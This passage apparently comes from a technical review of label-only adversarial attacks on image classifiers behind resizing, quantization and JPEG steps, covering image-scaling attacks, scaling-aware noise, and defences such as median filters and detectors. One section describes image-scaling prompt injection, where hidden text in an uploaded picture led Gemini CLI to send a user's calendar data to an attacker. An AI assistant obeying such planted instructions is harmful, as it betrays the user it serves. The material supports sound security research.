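| JPEG, quality 100 | 224 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 224 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 224 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 6.0 |

In their abstract, Sitawarin and colleagues say that a single preprocessor makes the best attacks up to seven times less effective. In this table, only bilinear resizing from 1,024 pixels reaches that factor. They give the bilinear distance as 28.5 in the text but 25.5 in the tables. The tables are probably right, since 28.5 would make the factor 7.9. Their poster also includes the phrase "up to 7x", but there they compare unaware attacks with attacks that use knowledge of the preprocessing.

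Neural compression, in which a trained network replaces JPEG, led to even larger distances in some tests. Sitawarin and colleagues report 33.8 for one such model in their slides. That experiment used 256 by 256 images, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.6 for the network without preprocessing. The paper also gives 25.7 in another table for what seems to be the same model and setting, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

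The study also briefly tested two other networks. On EfficientNetV2-Tiny behind nearest-neighbour resizing, targeted attacks made without knowledge of the preprocessing ended at about four times the distance of those made with it, and on DeiT3-Small behind JPEG, at about twice the distance.

### How much of the increase is image size

Changing each value by the same amount gives a larger ℓ2 distance in a larger image. For a photograph of 1,024 pixels per side, the distance should be 1,024/224 = 4.57 times the distance at the network's input size. The measured ratio under nearest-neighbour resizing is 16.5/3.6 = 4.58. The paper does not make this comparison, but its other results fit the rule. For photographs of 256 and 512 pixels per side, the predicted distances are 4.1 and 8.2, and the measured ones are 3.9 and 8.1. For the crop, the predicted distance is 4.1 and the measured one is 4.2.

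The match is so close because HopSkipJump draws random noise for every pixel, including those the system ignores. A well-tuned attack can proceed on the pixels that survive nearest-neighbour resizing much as it would against the bare network, because its step sizes grow with the distance. Meanwhile, it accumulates random changes to the other 95% of pixels, which have no effect. The attacker can't tell from the labels that these changes are useless, and the binary search towards the original shrinks useful and useless changes in the same proportion.

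Whether nearest-neighbour resizing makes the attack harder therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to limit the strength of the noise or the total distance. Resizing doesn't affect the strength, since the typical change is 2.4 steps with or without it. It does make the total distance 4.6 times as large, but almost all of that increase is avoidable, since an attack that accounted for the resizing ended at a distance of 3.7.

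Apart from the effect of image size, bilinear interpolation forces the attacker to make larger changes to each value. The typical change is 1.55 times that of the attack on the bare network, mostly because each new pixel is a weighted average of four old ones. The weights depend on where the new pixel falls between the old ones, and the sum of their squares, averaged over all positions, is 4/9. Independent random changes to the four pixels therefore produce a change only √(4/9) = 2/3 as large in the new pixel, so the attacker has to make them 1.5 times larger to compensate.

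Bicubic interpolation gives most of the weight to the closest pixels, so less of the noise cancels. The same calculation gives a factor between 1.17 and 1.23, depending on the software's bicubic weights, and the measured factor is 1.25. The other untargeted attacks show similar differences. For both the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT, the distance with bilinear resizing was 1.54 times the distance with nearest-neighbour resizing.

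If cancellation is the reason, the interpolation method should hardly matter to an attack such as QEBA, whose coarse noise changes neighbouring pixels together. When QEBA did not account for the preprocessing, its targeted distances from 1,024 pixels were 90.5 with nearest-neighbour, 90.3 with bilinear and 91.2 with bicubic interpolation. The smooth noise avoided the extra distance that averaging adds, but the image size still made the attack harder, since the strongest targeted attack on the network without preprocessing ended at 19.1.

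### Rounding and compression

Quantization to 4 bits and JPEG at quality 60 don't change the size of the image, so image size can't explain their increases of 2.7 and 2.6 times. The attacker needs stronger noise, with a typical change of 6 steps per value instead of 2.4. An unaware attacker needs a larger change per value against these two methods than against any of the resizing methods, although resizing produces the largest factors in total distance.

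Few photo services round to 4 bits, but almost every ordinary image file has 8-bit values, so the increase of 1.4 times at 8 bits applies to nearly anyone who uploads a file, even if the system does nothing else to it. The result for JPEG at quality 100 is harder to interpret because its distance of 3.5 is below the 5.0 for 8-bit rounding alone, even though JPEG encoders normally start from 8-bit pixels. The experiment may have compressed the picture without first rounding the pixel values, in which case 3.5 is too low for a real file.

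A real pipeline combines several steps, and their costs seem to multiply. Sitawarin and colleagues ran unaware targeted QEBA on three combinations. The predictions below multiply the bare-network distance of 19.1 by the separate factors for resizing and for rounding or compression:

| Pipeline | Predicted distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| Resize 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, 8-bit quantization | 126 | 122.4 |
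| Resize 512 to 224, 6-bit quantization | 92 | 89.8 |
| Resize 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG quality 60 | 250 | 283.1 |

The last distance corresponds to a typical change of 41 steps out of 255, which a person would easily notice. An attacker who ignores the preprocessing can therefore use all 5,000 queries on a targeted attack and still have an obviously altered image.

In these experiments the attacker queries the classifier through the preprocessing, so the finished image fools the real pipeline, however large the change has become. If the attacker builds the image without the preprocessing and it is compressed afterwards, it may no longer fool the classifier. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested this with score-based attacks in *How stealthy is stealthy?*. They altered pictures of cats until a network classified them as dogs, then compressed the results as JPEGs. They counted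 an image as surviving if the network's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. The survival rate ranged from 1.3% for the weakest of the four attacks to 18.7% for the strongest.

Panebianco and colleagues attribute the better results to coarser changes. Their own attack, ECLIPSE, blurs its gradient estimates, and the runner-up, the Square Attack, lays large squares over the picture. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because SimBA-DCT, the attack with the lowest survival rate, also works mainly with low frequencies. Human viewers found its changes hard to see, and rounding may erase even coarse changes if they are too faint.

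*MissClick* (2026) found a similar loss in attacks on models that locate buttons and other elements in screenshots. These attacks don't rely on labels alone, and they weren't designed to account for preprocessing. On one model, the untargeted attack succeeded 75% of the time on unprocessed images. Either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur reduced that to below 21%. According to the paper, this doesn't establish robustness against an attacker who takes the preprocessing into account.

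Compression can make a classifier easier to fool. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) applied a one-step gradient attack to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred categories. The attack reduced accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and to 8.5% when the attacker made the same kind of change after JPEG compression, where an ordinary user can't alter the image. Part of the difference may come from the compression itself, which can lower accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. In *MissClick*, JPEG at quality 75 reduced one model's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%.

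The results of Sitawarin and colleagues avoid both problems because their attacker changes only the submitted image, and they measure the distance on that image. An untargeted attack that accounted for JPEG compression at quality 60 ended at a distance of 1.5, less than half the 3.6 for the network without preprocessing. So closer adversarial examples exist when the images are compressed, and the attack that ignored the compression ended at 9.2 because it failed to find them.

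### The effect of attack settings

All the distances above come from tuned attacks, and tuning matters a great deal when there is preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the right settings usually shorten the distance by a factor of about 1.5. The largest reduction was by a factor of 15, for a HopSkipJump attack that already accounted for JPEG compression. In many cases, better settings helped more than a stronger algorithm.

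Tuning helps the unaware HopSkipJump attack much more against some preprocessing steps than others. It reduced the distance only from 4.4 to 4.2 with the crop, but from 28.5 to 16.5 with nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 pixels, and from 29.1 to 5.0 with 8-bit quantization. Someone who ran the attack with its default settings could conclude that saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file makes the network eight times harder to attack, when most of that increase comes from not tuning the attack.

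The setting that matters here controls the size of HopSkipJump's moves. The default is 10, but values of 1,000 or 10,000 were almost always better. Larger moves presumably help because rounding doesn't erase them. Rounding may matter even when images are resized without quantization, because computers also store pixel values with limited precision. With Chen and colleagues' original formula, a probe on a 1,024-pixel photograph at a distance of 16.5 changes a typical value by about 0.000000003. The 32-bit numbers common in neural-network software can't represent a change that small for most pixel values.

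The attacks also differ in how much tuning they need. Under nearest-neighbour resizing, Sign-OPT's untargeted distance stayed between 24.8 and 25.4 across five settings, while the Boundary Attack's ranged from 21.2 to 134.1. With its best setting, the older Boundary Attack beat both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump with its default settings.

QEBA's main setting is the coarseness of the grid on which it draws noise. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 pixels, a grid 32 times smaller on each side reduced the targeted distance from 138.7 to 90.5. The best reduction factors for photographs of 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels were 8, 16 and 32 respectively, which give a 32 by 32 grid in each case. An attacker who knows how the submitted image relates to the network's input can therefore narrow the search for good settings.

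The reported distances don't account for the queries this search would take. Sitawarin and colleagues ran every setting and kept the best, while a real attacker would first have to use queries on a few sample images to choose one. This adds few queries per picture if the attacker plans to alter thousands, but for a single picture the table understates the distance an attacker would reach with the same total number of queries.

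### More queries or a larger change

Many attackers set a maximum size for the change, as in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, and want to know how many queries it takes to get below it. A sevenfold increase in distance at 5,000 queries doesn't mean that they need seven times as many queries.

The relation between the two measures depends on how quickly the distance falls as the attacker makes more queries. In tests of untargeted HopSkipJump on a bare ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues found a median distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. If a preprocessor multiplied all these distances by 2.7, about the effect of 4-bit quantization in the other study, an attacker would need about 20,000 queries to reach 2.30, four times as many as before. Earlier in the attack, the same multiplier would increase the number of queries by a smaller factor because the distance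 falls faster, by a factor of 4.2 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

This calculation assumes that extra queries keep helping, which may not be true for unaware attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues ran targeted QEBA with budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries, behind nearest-neighbour resizing and behind JPEG at quality 60. The distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attack never got as close to the original image as the attack that used knowledge of the preprocessing.

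With resizing, the unaware attack's distance was 4.5 to 4.8 times the aware attack's at every query budget, as expected if the unaware attack always wastes the same share of its change on pixels that resizing ignores. With JPEG, the ratio grew from 1.1 at 500 queries to 2.5 beyond 10,000, probably because the large changes early in an attack survive compression, while the small refinements that come later often don't.

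These results are all for attacks that minimize ℓ2 distance. Under an ℓ∞ limit, only the largest change to any pixel value counts, so altering pixels that preprocessing discards doesn't add to the size of the change. Cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing should therefore not force an attack such as RayS to make larger changes, but the attack would waste queries reversing the signs of changes in parts of the image that never reach the classifier.

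## When the resizing step is itself the weakness

An attacker who knows which few pixels survive resizing can hide a second picture in them and leave the rest unchanged. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) built such images automatically. One looked like a sheep at full size and like a wolf after the software shrank it. Baidu's image classification service labeled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

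Researchers call an attack that exploits the resizing step an image-scaling attack. The idea goes back at least to *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), which points out that an attacker can put anything in the pixels that nearest-neighbour interpolation ignores.

### Which pixels count

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to the scaling ratio β and the kernel width σ. The scaling ratio is the original side length divided by the new one. The kernel width is the number of original pixels along a row that the interpolation method uses for each new pixel.

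The table covers a row shrunk by a factor of 4, so each new pixel replaces four old ones. It gives the weight of each old pixel, calculated from the formulas in the OpenCV library, and the smallest ℓ2 change to the four old pixels that darkens the new pixel by 0.4. Area scaling averages all four equally.

| Method | Kernel width | Weights of the four old pixels | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
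| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.57 |
| Bicubic | 4 | −0.09, 0.59, 0.59, −0.09 | 0.47 |
| Area | 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.80 |

With nearest-neighbour interpolation, the attacker darkens one pixel in each block of four, and the other three still show the original picture. Area scaling forces the attacker to darken the whole block, which a person will see. Bicubic interpolation uses all four pixels but gives the outer two so little weight that it protects less than bilinear does.

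At a ratio of 8, bilinear interpolation still reads only two pixels, now out of every eight in each row. In a square picture, the share of pixels that affect the resized version is at most (σ/β)². This gives the 19% mentioned earlier for bilinear interpolation when a photograph shrinks from 1,024 pixels per side to 224. If the attacker submits the same picture at 2,048 pixels per side, the share falls below 5%. The attacker usually chooses the upload size, and so has some control over how much of the picture the system ignores.

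To build the image, the attacker takes an original x and a small picture z that the classifier should receive, and looks for the smallest change δ that brings every value of t(x + δ) within a tolerance ε of z. Each pixel in the shrunken image is a weighted sum of pixels in the larger one, so this is a standard quadratic optimization problem. Xiao and colleagues solved it one column or row at a time to save computation. Their method worked on the default resizing functions of the neural network frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They also reported misclassifications on cloud services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent.

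### Averaging over every pixel

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures, using scaling ratios from 2 to 10 and VGG19, an older network. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, VGG19 nearly always recognized the hidden picture after shrinking, and at ratios above 5, the 36 volunteers who viewed the pictures before shrinking missed most of the hidden ones.

The results for Pillow, another common imaging library, were very different. The network usually still recognized the hidden picture, but with bilinear and bicubic resizing the volunteers always saw it too. Pillow widens its kernel as the ratio grows, so its bilinear method reads 2β old pixels per row instead of two. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) calls this feature antialiasing and also found that it made these attacks ineffective. "Bilinear" on a list of preprocessing steps can therefore mean a vulnerable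 operation or a fairly safe one. When Quiring and colleagues surveyed the libraries, PyTorch used Pillow and Caffe used OpenCV.

Area scaling held up even against attacks that Quiring and colleagues designed specifically for it. These attacks always produced the wrong label, but largely overwrote the original picture. The researchers then made the task easier by choosing originals that already resembled the hidden picture. This raised the average similarity to the original to 16 decibels in the better of two attacks, just above the 15 decibels below which they counted an attack as failed, but the hidden picture was still visible in every image.

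Averaging works as a defence partly because people do something similar when viewing a large picture from a distance, so whatever survives the averaging tends to be visible to them too.

Developers can't always switch to a safer resizing method, because a network trained on images resized one way may lose accuracy on images resized another way. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed two filters, applied before resizing, that replace only the pixels that determine the resized image. The median filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of the surrounding pixels, and the random filter replaces it with one of the surrounding pixels chosen at random. Both filters blocked every standard attack. On unaltered pictures, the median filter preserved the network's original prediction about 99% of the time. The random filter did so 89% to 98% of the time, depending on the library and the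 resizing method.

### A correct label for the wrong picture

In a scaling attack, t(x′) really is a picture of a wolf, so "wolf" is the correct label for it, whereas in an ordinary adversarial example t(x′) still looks like the original and the classifier gets it wrong. A better classifier therefore doesn't help, and Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would work even on a network that no adversarial example could fool. The attacker also doesn't need to search for the decision boundary. Once they know the resizing method and size, they can use the same procedure for any pair of pictures.

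The drawback is that the change is large. Two unrelated pictures might typically differ by 0.3 per value. Replacing one with the other in the 150,528 values that the classifier receives takes an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.3 × √150,528 ≈ 116, even when the attacker has to alter only one pixel of the original image for each pixel of the resized one. By comparison, the best untargeted attack on the bare ResNet-18 ended at a distance of 3.6.

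Such a large change leaves traces. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes three checks. The first shrinks the picture, enlarges it and compares the result with the upload. The second applies a filter that keeps the darkest pixel in each neighbourhood, which exposes the hidden picture. The third looks for extra peaks in the frequency spectrum, because the altered pixels form a regular grid. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report that their detectors reliably catch attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker knows about the detectors.

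### Hiding a small change instead of a whole picture

In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) combined image-scaling attacks with adversarial examples. They placed the small adversarial change in the pixels that determine the resized image, and found that change using only the classifier's labels. Their technique, Scaling-aware Noise Sampling (SNS), extends existing decision-based attacks, and later work on preprocessor-aware attacks uses it as a baseline.

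On a large photograph, most of the random noise that HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use disappears in the resizing. SNS changes only the way the attacker draws this noise:

1. Draw random noise u at the size the classifier receives, such as 224 by 224.
2. Calculate full-size noise U that produces roughly this change after resizing.
3. Use U in place of the attack's usual noise.

An exact answer to the second step would require solving a scaling attack for every probe, thousands of times per image. Gao and colleagues instead take the gradient, with respect to U, of

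‖t(x + U) − (t(x) + u)‖₂².

The attacker calculates this on their own computer, without queries, but has to know the resizing method. For ordinary resizing, the gradient at U = 0 distributes each value of u among the original pixels that contribute to it, in proportion to their weights. In the row of four with bilinear interpolation, the two middle pixels get equal shares and the outer two get nothing. The result has the wrong sign and scale, but this doesn't matter because u is random noise and the attack rescales it. In a test on 50 face pictures with 10,000 queries each, the shortcut ended at a distance of 1.72 and the exact calculation at 1.68.

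Unlike QEBA, SNS doesn't rely on the gradient varying smoothly across the picture, at least when the resizing is a fixed weighted sum. The label depends only on the resized image, so the whole gradient lies in the space SNS samples from.

### Results without a scaling defence

Gao and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images of 672 by 672 pixels, allowing up to 25,000 queries per image. OpenCV's bilinear method reduced the images to 224 by 224, a ratio of 3. The team also attacked a ResNet-34 that classifies portraits by whether the mouth is slightly open.

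They divided each distance by the scaling ratio, which removes the effect of image size described in the previous section. These are the median distances for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of images with a scaled distance of at most 1.0:

| Target and attack | 10,000 queries | 15,000 | 20,000 | Success at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare network | 1.78 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 53% |
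| Resizing, without SNS | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 60% |
| Resizing, with SNS | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 90% |
| Resizing and median filter, SNS only | 6.01 | 3.29 | 2.31 | 34% |
| Resizing and median filter, SNS adapted to the filter | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 67% |

Large images give the attacker little advantage without SNS. An attacker using SNS does better with 10,000 queries than with 20,000 against the bare network. Sign-OPT improved similarly, from 0.99 to 0.32 at 20,000 queries.

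Gao and colleagues conclude that a vulnerable resizing step makes the system easier to attack, while Sitawarin and colleagues found no such benefit for an attacker who accounts for resizing. The two results agree once the distances are in the same units. Without the division by 3, the SNS attack ends at a distance of 0.84 after 20,000 queries, and the attack on the bare network ends at 0.94. The total change is nearly the same, but the SNS attack spreads it over nine times as many pixels, which makes it harder to see.

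The portraits show how much the choice of image size matters. After 10,000 queries, the scaled distance was 5.26 for the bare network, 1.73 at a ratio of 3, and 1.03 at a ratio of 5, so resizing reduced it by factors of almost exactly 3 and 5. At odd whole-number ratios, the centre of each new pixel falls on the centre of an old one, so OpenCV's bilinear method copies that pixel. At a ratio of 4 it averages four pixels equally, and by the same arithmetic the distance should fall by a factor of only 2. The experiments therefore used favourable ratios, although an attacker who can upload images of any size can choose such a ratio too.

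Building the adversarial example first and hiding it afterwards works much less well than doing both together. Gao and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on the network without the resizing step, then used a scaling attack to embed the result in the large image. Even with 20,000 queries, this did worse than the combined attack with 5,000. Decision-based attacks produce examples very close to the decision boundary, so a small embedding error can restore the correct label.

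### Results against the scaling defences

The median filter slows an attack that doesn't account for it. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker keeps raising the middle one. The median rises with it until both reach 3, and then stops. Any further increase adds to the distance from the original image without affecting the classifier, so a search along a fixed direction can waste many queries.

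Gao and colleagues calculated the noise using a weighted average instead of the median. This average leaves out the lowest and highest fifth of the values and gives more weight to those near the median. The noise then changes several pixels at once, and the attack's line searches make progress again. The real system still applies the true median, so the labels remain accurate.

The filter works as intended when an attacker wants to insert a completely different picture, which requires rewriting about half the pixels around each point. Adversarial examples mostly need smaller changes, which can require altering fewer pixels. For example, nine pixels with the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 have a median of 0.5. Raising the median to 0.9 requires changing four of them, by as much as 0.4, but raising it to 0.55 requires changing only one, by 0.05.

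The defence proposed by Quiring and colleagues stopped hidden pictures in their tests, but it does not prevent hidden adversarial changes. They had described it as preventing all possible attack variants. The median filter still removes most of the attacker's advantage. At 20,000 queries, it raises the scaled distance from 0.28 to 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the bare network. The attack on the filtered system ends at a total ℓ2 distance of about 2.0 from the original image, twice that of the attack on the bare network.

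The detectors from *Decamouflage* offered no protection in these tests. When Gao and colleagues shrank and enlarged their adversarial images, the results differed from the originals in much the same way as they do for ordinary pictures, and the spectrum showed no extra peaks. They note that a detector trained on such images might work, but they didn't test one.

Only the random filter withstood the attack. A common way to attack a randomized defence is to average over many random draws, which would normally multiply the number of queries. Gao and colleagues avoided the extra queries by calculating the average effect of the filter and the resizing offline. But that effect is a plain average over all pixels, the same as area scaling, so no pixels have extra weight that the attack could use to hide a change.

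Tests with full access to a network gave the same result. Attacks on large images did no better than attacks on small ones when the system used the random filter, OpenCV's area scaling or Pillow's bilinear method. In all three cases, the network itself is as easy to fool as before, and the attacker loses only the extra benefit from resizing.

### A test on a commercial service

Gao and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump against Tencent's image analysis service, which Xiao and colleagues had found to use OpenCV's bilinear resizing. They allowed 3,000 queries for each of 100 ImageNet pictures, at a cost of $1.18 per picture. The service returns five labels with scores, but the algorithm received only a yes-or-no result for whether the attack had succeeded, meaning that the score of the original top label had fallen below 10%.

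| Queries | Median scaled distance, ordinary attack | With SNS | Success within 2.0, ordinary attack | With SNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.57 | 4.24 | 10.9% | 25.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.64 | 2.93 | 18.2% | 43.1% |
| 3,000 | 7.42 | 1.92 | 21.8% | 51.7% |

SNS more than doubled the success rate at every budget, so knowledge of the resizing step is useful outside the laboratory as well. The exact figures are less certain. The percentages are consistent with totals of 55 pictures for the ordinary attack and 58 for SNS, which suggests that many of the 100 didn't yield a usable result. The ordinary attack's median also gets worse between 2,000 and 3,000 queries, which shouldn't happen if the attack keeps its best image.

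### Instructions that appear after shrinking

Image scaling has since become a way to attack AI assistants that read pictures. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits hid instructions in pictures that looked harmless at full size. When the system shrank a picture before passing it to the model, the text became readable and the model followed it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system processes for someone else.

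The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to the automation service Zapier. A user uploaded a picture, and the assistant sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. The firm reports that the technique also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company.

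In this attack, the model reads the text correctly, much as the classifier correctly labels the wolf, and the harm comes from what the model does next. The attacker doesn't want a wrong label and doesn't collect labels to search for a decision boundary, so the query budgets in the earlier experiments don't measure the effort this attack takes.

The theft of the calendar data also depended on the assistant's permissions, because the Zapier setup in the demonstration approved every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits recommends requiring confirmation for sensitive actions, limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and always showing users the image that the model receives. The post includes no success rates and no response from Google or the other vendors. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that a related attack, which adjusts its images automatically, succeeded 84.5% of the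 time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while fixed scaling attacks averaged 32.1%.

Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing algorithm. This seems at odds with the strong results for area scaling, but one attack supports the advice. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend letter shapes into busy textures such as foliage or woven cloth. The texture obscures the letters at 512 by 512 pixels, but at 64 by 64 it has largely blurred away, which makes the letters easier to read. The method doesn't seem to depend on the resizing step skipping pixels, so area scaling, which averages over all of them, would probably not stop it. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people can't see the text.

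In 58.75% of cases across four commercial models, the model did not read the hidden instruction in the full-size image but did read it after the image was resized to 64 by 64 pixels. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 6.85% at 224 by 224, the usual input size for classifiers in this field. When the researchers placed the images on web pages, AI agents followed the hidden instructions only about 4% of the time.

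General-purpose image clean-up did little against this attack. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports a similar problem with prompt injections that don't rely on scaling. None of the defences it tested, which included halving the image's resolution and enlarging it again, brought the success rate close to zero on every model.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with ScaleGuard, a detector that checks whether a picture's content stays consistent across several sizes. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had one round to adapt to it. It rejected none of the matched clean pictures. One round of adaptation is a mild test, since the median filter also looked secure until Gao and colleagues designed an attack to get past it.

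## Attacks that use knowledge of the preprocessing

SNS adapts an attack's random noise to one kind of preprocessing, resizing. Sitawarin and colleagues designed two attacks that cover more steps. The Bypassing Attack removes cropping and resizing from the search. The Biased-Gradient Attack handles steps that the attacker can't remove this way, such as quantization and JPEG compression. For both, the attacker must know the preprocessing t, but can often work it out with some extra queries.

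Sitawarin and colleagues claim in their abstract that attacks that use knowledge of the preprocessing are as effective as attacks on the network alone. Their measurements support this claim for only some preprocessing steps.

### The Bypassing Attack

Suppose a system shrinks every upload to 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who knows this can shrink the photograph on their own computer and submit the small version. The resizing step then has nothing left to do, and the classifier receives exactly the values that the attacker submitted. The attack has two phases:

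1. Calculate t(x) and run any decision-based attack on it, as if the system had no preprocessing. This produces a small adversarial image, m.
2. Find the full-size image x′ that is closest to the original photograph x and that the system will turn into m.

Only the first phase queries the classifier. In the second, the recovery phase, the attacker minimizes ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to t(x′) = m.

Recovery is simple for a crop. The attacker replaces the middle of the original picture with m and leaves the margin unchanged. No other image that crops to m can be closer to the original, because all such images have m in the middle and the unchanged margin adds nothing to the distance.

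Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted sum of old ones, so t(x) = Mx, where x is the original image written as a list of numbers and each row of the matrix M holds the weights for one new pixel. Most of the weights are zero. The attacker can calculate M from the interpolation formula, or build it by setting one pixel at a time to 1 in an otherwise zero image, resizing the image and recording the output. The second method takes longer but includes any differences between a particular software library and the formula.

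Many full-size images shrink to the same m. The one closest to the original is

x′ = x + M⁺(m − Mx), where M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

M⁺, the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of M, turns a desired change in the small image into the smallest change to the large image that produces it. Earlier scaling attacks approximated this change through repeated small adjustments, but the formula gives it directly.

Suppose the first phase raised one pixel of the small image by 0.2, and that pixel corresponds to two pixels in the photograph. If the system copies the first pixel and ignores the second, the attacker changes them by (0.2, 0), which has a norm of 0.2. If the system averages the two, then M = (0.5, 0.5) and MMᵀ = 0.5, so M⁺ = (1, 1)ᵀ. The attacker therefore changes them by (0.2, 0.2), which has a norm of √0.08 ≈ 0.283. Raising only the first pixel by 0.4 would change the average by the same amount, but with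 a norm of 0.4.

The formula places no limits on the pixel values. If one of the two pixels is white, it can't get brighter, so the attacker has to raise the other one by more. The recovered values also fall between the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store. Since m lies very close to the decision boundary, rounding them could restore the correct label, so the attacker may need to go slightly past the boundary.

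### Two conditions for bypassing

First, the preprocessor has to be idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once: t(t(x)) = t(x). The attacker submits images they have already processed, and the system processes them again. A second pass makes no difference if the image already has the right size.

A chain of idempotent steps isn't always idempotent. The ResNet-18 recipe resizes an image to 256 by 256 and then crops it to 224 by 224. If the attacker submits a 224 by 224 image, the system enlarges it and cuts off the edges, so the classifier receives a magnified version of the middle. The attacker can avoid this by adding a margin that brings the image to 256 by 256. The resizing then changes nothing, and the crop removes only the margin. To recover an image, the attacker undoes the steps in reverse order, first restoring the original margin of the 256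 by 256 image and then applying the pseudo-inverse of the resizing.

This procedure relies on the service accepting small images. If the service doesn't accept them, the attacker could use the formula to turn every query into a full-size image. The classifier would receive the same values and return the same labels, as long as the pixel values stay within range and rounding doesn't change them. This takes more computation but no extra queries.

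The second condition is that the preprocessor's output can vary continuously, because HopSkipJump relies on tiny probes and binary searches. Quantization violates this condition, so an attacker can't run such algorithms directly on the classifier's input.

### The Biased-Gradient Attack

For such steps, the attacker keeps working on the original image but uses t to interpret each label. The Biased-Gradient Attack modifies attacks that estimate a gradient from random probes, such as HopSkipJump and QEBA. Each round, starting from the current image xₖ, goes as follows:

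1. Draw random directions u₁, …, uₙ and create the probes xₖ + r·uᵢ.
2. Apply t to each probe and submit the result, t(xₖ + r·uᵢ).
3. Calculate the change that the classifier received, t(xₖ + r·uᵢ) − t(xₖ), and scale it to length 1. Call this direction uᵢ′.
4. Average the directions, with φᵢ = +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a correct one: v = (1/n) · Σᵢ φᵢ·uᵢ′.
5. Convert v into a direction for the original image and take the attack's usual step.

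Preprocessing the queries doesn't change their labels if t is idempotent, because the system would have turned the unprocessed queries into the same images. The benefit comes from the third step, in which the attacker matches each label to the change that caused it.

With 4-bit quantization, for example, the levels are 1/15, or about 0.067, apart. If two pixels have the values 0.49 and 0.60, the system rounds them to 0.467 and 0.600. A probe that adds 0.02 to each makes them 0.51 and 0.62, which the system rounds to 0.533 and 0.600. Ordinary HopSkipJump would treat the label as equal evidence about both pixels, although only the first pixel's rounded value changed. The modified attack uses the direction (1, 0) instead of (0.71, 0.71).

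The name comes from statistics, where an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. The directions uᵢ′ cluster around changes that survive the preprocessing, so their average is biased towards those changes. This is mostly harmless, since changes that don't survive can't affect the label. But the probes still have to be large enough for some change to survive.

Step five uses the chain rule to convert v, a direction for the classifier's input, into a direction for the original image, which the attacker edits. The converted direction is Jᵀv, where J is the Jacobian of t, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output of t changes with each input. For resizing, J is M. With rounding, J would be zero almost everywhere because the output is constant between jumps, so the attacker would have no direction to move in.

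Sitawarin and colleagues therefore use smooth approximations of quantization and JPEG in this calculation. The labels still come from the real system, so an inaccurate approximation can make a step less useful but can't make the labels wrong. If a preprocessor has no usable formula, an attacker could train a neural network to imitate it and calculate the gradient from the network. Researchers have attacked the image-processing hardware in cameras this way.

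The recovery phase also has to change, since the pseudo-inverse works only for linear steps. If m is the adversarial image in model space, the attacker looks for the full-size image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ·‖t(x′) − m‖₂².

The first term keeps x′ close to the original, and the second pulls its processed version towards m. Increasing λ brings the processed image closer to m but lets x′ move further from the original. The attacker uses a binary search to find the smallest λ that still produces a wrong label, which takes ten queries, one for each value of λ tried. The processed image doesn't have to match m exactly, as long as the classifier mislabels it.

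### Results for single preprocessors

The table compares attacks on ResNet-18 with and without knowledge of the preprocessing. The results with this knowledge are from the Bypassing Attack for the crop and the three resizing methods, and from the Biased-Gradient Attack for the other preprocessing methods. Each attack used its best settings and 5,000 queries per image. The resized photographs had 1,024 pixels per side.

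| Preprocessing | Untargeted HopSkipJump, unaware | Untargeted HopSkipJump, aware | Targeted QEBA, unaware | Targeted QEBA, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Resize, nearest | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
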